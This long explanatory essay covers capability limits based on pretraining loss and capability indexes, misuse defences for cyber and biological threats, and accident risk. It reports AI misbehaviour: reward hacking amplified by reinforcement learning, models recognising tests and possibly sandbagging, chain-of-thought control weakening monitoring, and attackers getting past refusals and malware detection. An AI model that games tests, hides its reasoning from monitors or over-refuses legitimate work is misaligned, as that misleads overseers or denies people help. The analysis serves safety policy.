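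backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters will fail if small, unmonitored clusters are enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, is less alarmed. McCandlish said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov also works through a guess: if Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods found since then make each operation worth three times as much, another developer would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. On those numbers monitoring would still work, but with a much smaller margin than before.

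### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss takes account of better methods, because it measures the result of the first stage of training and ignores how much computation went in. In that stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. A tester then gives it text that the developer kept out of the collection. For each token, the tester looks up the probability, p, that the model had assigned to the token that actually came next. For n tokens,

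loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, which is why people also call the loss "log-perplexity".

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, so the loss is their average, 2.30, and the perplexity is 10. This means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A better model might give the same three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.08, for a loss of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5.

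Lower figures are better, so a capability limit would forbid a developer to go *below* a certain loss.

One way to judge an AI system is by how well it predicts words, because a model can predict the next line of a proof or a program much better if it has picked up some of the reasoning behind it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because anyone who can predict a text well can store it in a shorter code. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in AI merely harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

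### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki published this argument on 22 November 2026, with loss figures for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The rule therefore requires measuring both the model and the laboratory's ability to oversee it, and the second measurement is at least as hard to define.

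Loss has several advantages as a measure for a capability limit. It summarizes broad ability in one number, and it can still distinguish between models that all score near the top of an exam. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can measure it before starting reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Many of the risks may first appear in that stage.

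In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. GPT-4o (2024) has a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model has already reached 0.732.

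OpenAI measured all this on code from its own codebase, so other companies cannot simply adopt the same number. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the test data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder guesses, so the average loss per token changes even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. By Anthropic's own figures, its best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the two models score within about three points of each other on Anthropic's capability index. A common limit would require a shared set of test text that every company had kept out of its training data, and a correction for tokenizers. Without these, each company could only promise to limit its own progress on its own scale.

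Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, and this objection is harder to answer. Without such predictions, people can set a limit at a particular loss but can't say which dangers it will prevent.

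### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining.

OpenAI's models illustrate this. The table shows their losses and their scores on two capability indexes, where higher scores are better. The losses and the scores on Anthropic's index are from Kaplan's article, as reported by 机器之心. The scores on the public index, on which Anthropic's is based, are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

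| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130, depending on version |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are equally good at predicting text, but o1 is far more capable because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable, so a limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. This is unlikely to be a quirk of Anthropic's index, because the margins of error for o3 and GPT-4.5 in the public scores do not overlap. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

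Loss and index scores have also diverged over longer periods. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During those years, the best public index score began rising almost twice as fast, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Since early 2026, loss has fallen much faster, but the index has shown no comparable acceleration. The same fall in loss can therefore accompany a large or small gain in ability, depending on what else developers are doing. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, presents evidence against trusting perplexity blindly even for choosing between models, which is a much less demanding task than regulating them.

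### How much a loss limit would slow progress

If capability can grow at a fixed loss, a limit on loss slows capability growth but doesn't cap it. The best available estimate of such a limit's effect is from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on 30 November 2026. Outsiders cannot run OpenAI's or Anthropic's base models (models that have only been pretrained), so Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters.

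Ivanov measured how well each base model predicts text written after all the models' training data ends, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's score on the public index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. The formula estimates that scores rise by 6.9 points a year when perplexity stays the same (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52 per cent (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved as a group.

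Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. At 52 per cent of the usual speed, a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months, a delay of about 11 months. The ends of the interval give delays of about 4 and 22 months. The central figure is longer than the few months that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day waiting period, but the low end is about the same. The two estimates come from very different methods, and the perplexity limit would slow progress only once developers had reached it.

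The formula explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and the type of test text, such as web pages or code, makes little difference. This partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's curve reflects a growing focus on code. But 19 models over 18 months is a small sample, and restricting it to a single laboratory can change the central estimate considerably.

A bigger uncertainty is how developers would behave under a limit. Ivanov's models come from a period when companies could improve both pretraining and the later stages. If they could no longer improve pretraining, they would move people and computation to the later stages, and progress at fixed perplexity would probably speed up. That is why Ivanov says "at most". But the slowdown could also be greater than estimated. Developers can train open-weight models on the outputs of stronger closed ones, so some of the gains at fixed perplexity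 may have come from better pretraining elsewhere. A limit that applied to every developer would remove that source of gains.

### Gaming the limit

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it needs to be. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 research post, states the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a silly example from Ivanov, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable.

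More subtly, developers could change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls towards the end of pretraining, train partly on objectives other than next-token prediction, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. According to Kaplan, such choices could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. They would also do almost no commercial harm, because customers neither see the pretraining loss nor care about it. To get a low score on a broad capability test, however, a company would have to make its product worse or lie, and an auditor would be more likely to detect the lie.

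Even an honest company might be unsure at what point in training to measure. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a middle stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which developers use high-quality text and worked examples of reasoning. Lambert says it is unclear whether a "true base model", with hardly any ability to reason step by step, still exists. A rule about pretraining loss would have to specify where pretraining ends, and a developer near the limit would have a strong incentive to move ordinary text prediction into a later stage.

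### The push towards reinforcement learning

The third drawback is about safety. Kaplan expects that if laboratories could not improve pretraining beyond a certain point, they would build on smaller, cheaper base models and train those with very intensive reinforcement learning. Much of the industry's effort has already moved that way. Lambert says reinforcement learning now takes more computation than pretraining on balance, and cites the model Beam, whose developer pretrained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks and then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks.

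Kaplan thinks this route is more dangerous because reinforcement learning teaches a model to get rewards, and developers do not always reward the right thing. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and if one accidentally rewards cheating, intensive training will amplify it. Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments. In Anthropic's experience over several generations of models, those with stronger pretraining generalise better from alignment training.

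Kaplan's numerical evidence comes from four models that went through the later stages of training at the same time. Anthropic scored each for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also shows only how behaviour varied with the strength of the base model. A limit would lead companies to put a weaker base model through more reinforcement learning, and the four scores do not isolate the effect of doing so. Researchers have not yet settled which pressures in reinforcement learning make misaligned traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published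 the day before Kaplan's article, introduces a formal method for starting to measure them.

OpenAI has the opposite worry. A reasoning model usually writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which people or other AI systems can monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without a chain of thought. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. He replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and that limiting pretraining but not reinforcement learning is, on balance, the greater risk. He may well be right, but neither company has published a direct comparison of the two routes at equal capability, which would probably settle the question.

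Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measurements:

- a combined score on capability tests once training is complete
- targeted tests of whether a model can evade its monitors
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it

Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, since those are the ones most likely to speed up further development.

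### Scores on capability tests

A test score is the most direct measure of capability, but individual tests become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, random guessing would score 25 per cent, and GPT-3, the best model when the exam came out, scored 43.9. GPT-4 reached 86.4 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 without cheating, and a legal limit of, say, 95 per cent would never have stopped anyone. Companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

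Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the public index in the table above, deals with this by combining many tests into one scale. It uses *item response theory*, a statistical method also used to score school exams. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models do well on which tests. Models do not all need to take the same tests, so evaluators can add harder ones when the old ones no longer distinguish between models.

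The units are still somewhat arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 150, but nobody knows whether a rise from 170 to 180 adds as much danger as a rise from 130 to 140. Scores also depend on how testers set a model up. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could test its model in a weaker set-up, which would be much easier than making the model less capable.

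Tests also come late and can easily miss abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's release, warned that outside testers with shallow access might fail to bring out a dangerous ability that users would later find with more time and better techniques. This is still a problem. The rest of the title of METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If models increasingly recognise tests, as *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues, a model could also deliberately score low.

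### Thresholds in safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, the developer describes a dangerous ability, such as OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber capability, and says which safeguards are needed once a model has it. These thresholds are closer than any general score to the harms people worry about, because a model with an unremarkable average score could still be exceptionally good at breaking into networks.

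A developer usually has to combine many tests with its own judgement to decide whether a model has crossed such a threshold. General scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can help. Anthropic introduced its version of the index in its framework evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. But the tests may show only that the company cannot rule the ability out, as happened with OpenAI's cyber rating in August 2026. Whether that counts as crossing the threshold depends on the wording of the framework, which the company wrote and can rewrite. The company can also shrink the team that runs the tests. Because the assessment requires a capable model, the company may already have the dangerous system by the time it reaches an answer.

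Developers could use these measures in sequence, first using compute or loss to choose which models to examine closely, then using tests and danger thresholds to decide what happens next. The early measure would only have to be good enough to trigger a closer look, which is much easier than being the sole basis for deciding who must stop. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already argued that gains from outside pretraining could make regulation more diffuse and complex, and it recommended more transparency and oversight at whatever technical bottlenecks remain.

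### The user and the setting

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out who uses a system and where. A model scores the same whether a hospital's security team or an extortionist runs it. The trading programs behind the 2010 flash crash would have scored very low, but they could trade in live markets. A test of one agent may also be a poor guide to what thousands of agents could do together, or what the same agent could do with an employee's passwords.

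The last item on Kaplan's list measures more than capability, because how much research speeds up and how involved people are depend on what a company does with its model. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for the best model it had released. Outside criminals could not buy access to the stronger model, but Anthropic was already using it internally. How much harm it could do depended heavily on whether its work included building its successor and on who was checking that work.

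## Misuse: whether defences belong in the model or in the world around it

A nurse writing to patients and a fraudster writing to the nurse may ask an AI model for much the same email. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the model usually can't tell such people apart. The essay treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control, like electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main protection against misuse must be a *downstream defence*, placed where the harm would occur rather than in the model.

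### The argument for downstream defences

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks because honest and dishonest people can make the same request. If the model refuses everything a criminal might want, it will turn away many honest users, but if it refuses only what looks malicious, it will help any criminal who can make a request look innocent. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make an AI model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

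They also think that restricting models harms defenders. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. This has helped Google discover potential security problems. If developers made their models useless for such work, security teams would lose this help, while determined attackers could train their own models.

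Narayanan and Kapoor think safeguards in models are useful, but not that they should be the main defence against misuse. They say alignment training has reduced harmful and biased outputs and can hinder casual offenders.

### A phishing attack from start to finish

*Phishing* means sending a message that tricks the reader into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attack on an employee of a large company. The attacker first uses AI to scan social media profiles for personal information, as a recruiter might, and then to pick out employees who have posted personal details publicly, much as a marketing team chooses whom to contact. Suppose the AI finds a payroll clerk who has just written about a conference. It writes her a friendly message about the conference, with a link to a fake sign-in page. The request for this message looks like any other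 request for a persuasive email. The attacker then uses the password she typed to get into her account and exploit it.

By their account, none of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from combining them, and the plan for doing so exists only in the attacker's own software. This is convincing for the profiles, the list of names and the email, but less so for the break-in. Hardly anyone except a tester hired by the hospital has an honest reason to enter a stranger's account with a stolen password, so the request itself strongly suggests an attack. An attacker can still falsely claim to be running authorised tests, as the extortionist of 2025 did.

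The defences they recommend mostly act later in the attack. An email filter can catch the message by its suspicious patterns. If it gets through, security training may make the clerk wary, and if she clicks on the link, her browser can warn her about the site. If she has already given away her password, security features in the operating system may still keep the attacker out. People developed these defences over decades against human fraudsters, and most of them work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

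Defences outside the model still have to change as attackers change. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group got into accounts mainly through device code phishing. The victim enters a code on an email service's real sign-in page, which gives the attacker's device access to the account. A browser warning about dangerous websites doesn't help, because the website is genuine. A hospital would have to block device code sign-in for everyone who doesn't need it.

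### How much the developer can see

The same group's methods are a reason to doubt that AI developers lack context. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind a model that writes one email without being given the plan it belongs to. The Russian group, according to Anthropic, used AI workflows to research and register web domains, set up servers, send the emails and watch for people who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mostly to adjust the Claude Code instruction files that drove these workflows. So much of the plan passed through Anthropic's systems, where its investigators could connect the stages.

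Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk actors now differed from low-risk ones in how they combined and directed the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the harm comes from the combination. It is also a problem for their conclusion, because a company that runs a model can look for suspicious combinations across a whole account. Anthropic says it has updated its detection systems to do so. This monitoring is an access restriction that doesn't depend on the model's ability to judge a single request.

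Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model could judge its user's intentions better if it had extensive access to that person's information, but that such access would threaten privacy. It would break a basic rule of computer security, that every person and program should have only the access they need, and would create a new target for data thieves. This reply is persuasive about personal files, but less so about the requests that customers send to the company anyway.

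A more serious limitation of monitoring is that it can stop a campaign too late to protect the first victims. In one case, starting with a single stolen developer token (a kind of digital key), attackers gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic attributes the attack to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money. In another case, an attacker used an AI access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks, during which the activity would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Careful attackers could also divide the stages of an attack among several companies' AI systems, so that no company had enough information to recognise the plan.

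### Safeguards that sometimes fail

Nearly all safeguards, including downstream ones, stop some attacks and not others, so the choice between "too broad" and "ineffective" leaves them out. Anthropic describes how the Russian group used AI agents to test its malicious programs against security products, then modify and rebuild any that were recognised until they passed. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get past new detections faster than defenders can write them. Software that looks for known malicious programs may be about as brittle as a model's refusals.

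Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore requires downstream defences to work better than refusals, as well as refusals to fail. For phishing, downstream defences probably do work better. An email filter can use evidence the model didn't have when it wrote the message, such as the sender's address and how many similar messages arrived that morning. A second safeguard inside the hospital's network can still work if the filter fails.

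An over-broad refusal does more harm when more honest people want the same thing. Millions of people want help with persuasive emails, but very few want help making a virus spread more easily, so a developer can refuse the second request much more often without harming many honest users. The argument for downstream defences is therefore strongest where the dangerous request is also an ordinary one.

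Neither kind of safeguard does much to constrain the model's owner. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes this point in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Oman Observer, 2024) by imagining a "Corporation X" that controls very capable AI shortly before anyone builds superintelligence. The company could use its AI for any purpose, so safeguards against malicious customers wouldn't constrain it. He wants stronger institutions to control technology companies and governments.

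He also argues that no amount of safety research would have prevented a driver from using a car as a weapon in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. That is probably true, but a street barrier can protect pedestrians from such a driver, and a car that can't go fast will usually do less damage. The comparison is compatible with both defences outside the machine and limits on what the machine can do.

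### Uplift and its baseline

To know how much harm a safeguard on a model could prevent, people first need to know how much the model adds. *Uplift* is the difference AI assistance makes to what a given person could already do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the idea with a schematic formula:

C_eff = f(C_user, C_AI, X)

C_user is what the person can do unaided, C_AI is what the AI system can do, and X is the person's relevant outside access, such as tools or accounts. The function f combines these into C_eff, what the person can do with assistance. Uplift is the gap between C_eff and C_user. Nobody has measured the terms, so the formula can't produce a number, but it shows why the uplift from a model varies from person to person. An expert may gain little from advice that greatly improves a beginner's chances, and a beginner with excellent advice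 but no laboratory may still be unable to use it. The formula also allows for AI that makes its user worse at the task.

Measuring uplift requires an explicit comparison, for example between people who use AI and similar people who use conventional sources and tools. Suppose 10 in 100 beginners complete a task with a search engine and 30 in 100 complete it with a new AI model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. If nobody succeeded without help, testers who compared the new model with no help would report 30 points. But if beginners could already download an older model with which 25 in 100 succeed, withholding the new one would stop only 5 in 100.

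The right baseline depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI as a whole has made attacks easier should compare it with search engines. A company deciding whether to release a model should compare it with what people would use instead. Confusing the two baselines can make one company's restriction seem far more valuable than it is, or make AI's overall effect seem trivial.

Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, but its case studies have no comparison group. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in them. But the search used TruffleHog, a ready-made tool for finding such secrets, and the case doesn't show how many apps the same person would have searched without AI. The evidence is better for tasks where AI agents did most of the work. In one theft, agents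 did nearly everything, and the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A person working by hand would surely have been slower, though nobody can say by how much.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers seem to have taken up these methods quickly. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that cyberattacks had not yet risen comparably. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

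*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. Its makers designed it for red teaming, in which security staff attack a system with permission to find its weak points. Artex, the framework currently getting the most attention, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), these tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they exploit no new weaknesses. The agency thinks good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

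This is the best recent evidence for downstream defence. But the NCSC is describing what organisations could have prevented, and many of them didn't. They had left keys exposed and services unprotected, often for years, without consequence because nobody was looking. The agency says that AI can find such a mistake in minutes. These are old human mistakes that AI has made much more damaging. Someone who favours capability limits could accept every finding in the post and conclude that slower progress would give careless organisations time to catch up. Someone with the human-failure view could reply that those organisations have already had years to fix their mistakes.

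"Nearly everything" may not stay true for long. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range, a simulated network for testing attacks, that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the designers had planted no flaw in the range for the models to find. If attackers obtain similar models, fixing familiar weaknesses will matter just as much but may no longer be enough. The agency still recommends downstream measures, asking organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install software fixes within hours. Many hospitals would struggle to install fixes that quickly, since they can't restart some machines without disrupting care.

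Japan has the most dramatic figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists 166 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) cites 1,256 incidents for the whole of the previous fiscal year.

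The fivefold rise in daily reports doesn't measure AI's uplift, partly because one attack can produce many reports. The Commission notes that a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same event. A single attack can also affect many companies. In a later attack, on 13 November, hackers targeted one service run by the company Plaid and caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The Commission also sorts its reports by the number of people affected, which doesn't show whether the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) still attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, and that is plausible given what the NCSC has seen.

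### Whether defenders gain as much

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, because they can search their own systems and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and noted that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand security fixes in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

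Horne's colleague David Chismon is more pessimistic, at least about the short term. He thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because autonomous defensive systems aren't mature enough to rely on. Defenders have more to lose when an agent makes a mistake. An attacker whose agent accidentally crashes a server can move on to another victim, but if a hospital's defensive agent shuts down the wrong server, doctors may lose access to patient records. After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a repair, test it and install it everywhere.

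Defenders may still need capable AI, but this suggests they also need time to put it to use. A general release gives both sides the model on the same day, and in Chismon's view attackers will get more out of it at first. A restriction that gives defenders access before attackers could help with this problem.

### Biological weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the same approach to biology, placing the main defences where people buy materials and where suppliers screen orders. They also expect AI to get better at detecting dangerous genetic sequences. These measures are sensible, but the case for adding safeguards to the model is much stronger for biological threats than for cyberattacks.

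A hospital can often restore its computers from backups after an attack, and a fix for one victim's software can protect everyone else who uses it. Some cyber harm is permanent. The Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority, and no fix will make them secret again. But a single release of a contagious disease may be irreversible, because the disease could keep spreading and nobody can vaccinate a whole population overnight.

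Imperfect safeguards are more valuable under these conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups attempt to make a biological weapon and downstream checks have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 per cent. If safeguards in AI models independently stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. A safeguard that fails half the time would be poor protection against phishing emails, but halving the risk of a biological attack would be a great achievement. The benefit would be smaller if the people who could get past the model's safeguards were also the most likely to get past the downstream checks.

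The problem of missing context remains. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The research aimed to change how easily the virus spreads and how well it evades the immune system. People who apply for scientific funding may be legitimate scientists, but the text of an application won't establish whether they are. Anthropic has nevertheless added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could also help someone make a weapon. It has in effect chosen to block too much, so some legitimate scientists will lose useful help. That loss matters, but it affects far fewer people than a ban on persuasive emails would.

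David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist, is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the cases of misuse it reported. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), he calls the risks manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards. That may be right, but a company's report on the attempts it caught doesn't show how many it missed.

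The cases don't establish uplift either. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that better performance on an information task doesn't show that a person could carry out the work in a laboratory. If AI does substantially lower the barriers, they would treat access to models, laboratory practice, screening, monitoring and the public-health response as parts of one pathway. It would then be a mistake to rely on any one of them, including the downstream ones.

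### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried giving a model to defenders first. It restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This gave the selected organisations about two months' head start, at least over Anthropic's other customers.

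Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This slightly weakens the case for Project Glasswing, because defenders mainly need to find flaws, whereas attackers can do a lot of damage with a known flaw that the victim hasn't repaired. Still, software makers can use a model that exploits flaws to learn which of their hundreds of bugs are dangerous and decide what to fix first.

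Supporters of either framing can cite this episode. Anthropic acted because of what the model could do, before any criminal had used it, as supporters of capability limits think developers should. But it restricted access to the model to improve downstream defences, without making the model less able, and it went on to build stronger ones. On the whole, this fits the weak human-failure framing better, because the extra effort went into repairing software rather than slowing AI. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's version of that framing less well, because they want defenders in general to have powerful AI, and here one company chose the defenders. A small hospital outside the programme could benefit only indirectly, if its suppliers' software became safer.

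A company can probably restrict a model without depriving defenders of it, at least when it can tell who the defenders are. Checking the identity of a software company is much easier than judging the intentions behind an anonymous request.

It is harder to say whether Project Glasswing prevented any attacks. Software makers issued record numbers of patches over the summer, but other AI models could also have contributed to that. Many of the autumn's attackers got in through forgotten keys and unprotected services, which software makers cannot fix for their customers. Showing that the restriction made a difference would require an estimate of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

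### What open-weight models change

A head start like this depends on a company keeping control of its model. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, attackers can use that instead, and the restriction denies them only the extra uplift the restricted model would provide. The NCSC already names cheap, capable open models as one reason AI-assisted attacks have become so easy to mount, along with illegal resellers of access to commercial models. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that motivated attackers would train their own AI tools, but in practice many don't need to because they can use existing models.

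Open weights also prevent the company from seeing what its users do. When the model runs on an attacker's own computer, nobody can ban an account or connect the stages of an attack. Fewer case studies would reach the public, too. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people know strikingly little about how attackers use AI, and they acknowledge that the use of proprietary models might be easier to monitor.

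Open models have mixed effects on downstream defence. Defences have to cope with more attackers, but a hospital that no company selected for a special programme can download the same model and search its own network without asking anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models partly as a way to build this kind of resilience, though they concede that the policy could make a superintelligent system harder to control. An email filter also works equally well against messages from open and closed models, whereas an account ban is less effective against people using open models.

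The difficulty is greatest in biology, where defenders gain less from having the same model as an attacker and may not get a second chance. If a developer publishes a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, the only remaining checks are those downstream of the model. A narrow limit that keeps this one ability out of open-weight models is therefore much easier to justify than a limit on how well those models write persuasive emails.

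## Human error and institutional failure when AI works as designed

Email filters and checks on DNA orders exist to stop people who mean harm. They give much less protection against a well-meaning person who asks an AI system for something useful, gets it, and doesn't know it is also dangerous.

### The fusion power generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines asking a future language model to design a fusion power generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, so he posts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have clean, cheap electricity. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb, and before long anyone with a garage can build a nuclear weapon. Wentworth would have learned of this risk from the model if he had asked, but it never occurred to him.

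Whoever builds the first bomb is guilty of misuse, but the bomb became possible through an accident involving only a user who wanted to help and a model that did what he asked.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was unimpressed at first. He thought the story showed only that nobody can guarantee a tool will never cause harm, which he considered too obvious to mention. A knife, for example, isn't safe to give to a baby. He wanted an argument that the risk was large or that working on it would do a lot of good.

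Wentworth answers with a story about an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by mistake, until someone put a rubber wheel on that lever. He blames the design more than the pilots, and thinks AI has a much worse version of the same problem. He expects powerful AI to be most valuable on problems that are too complicated for people, where people are also least likely to know what could go wrong. He concludes that an AI system has to check the safety of its own outputs, much as a table saw can have an automatic shut-off.

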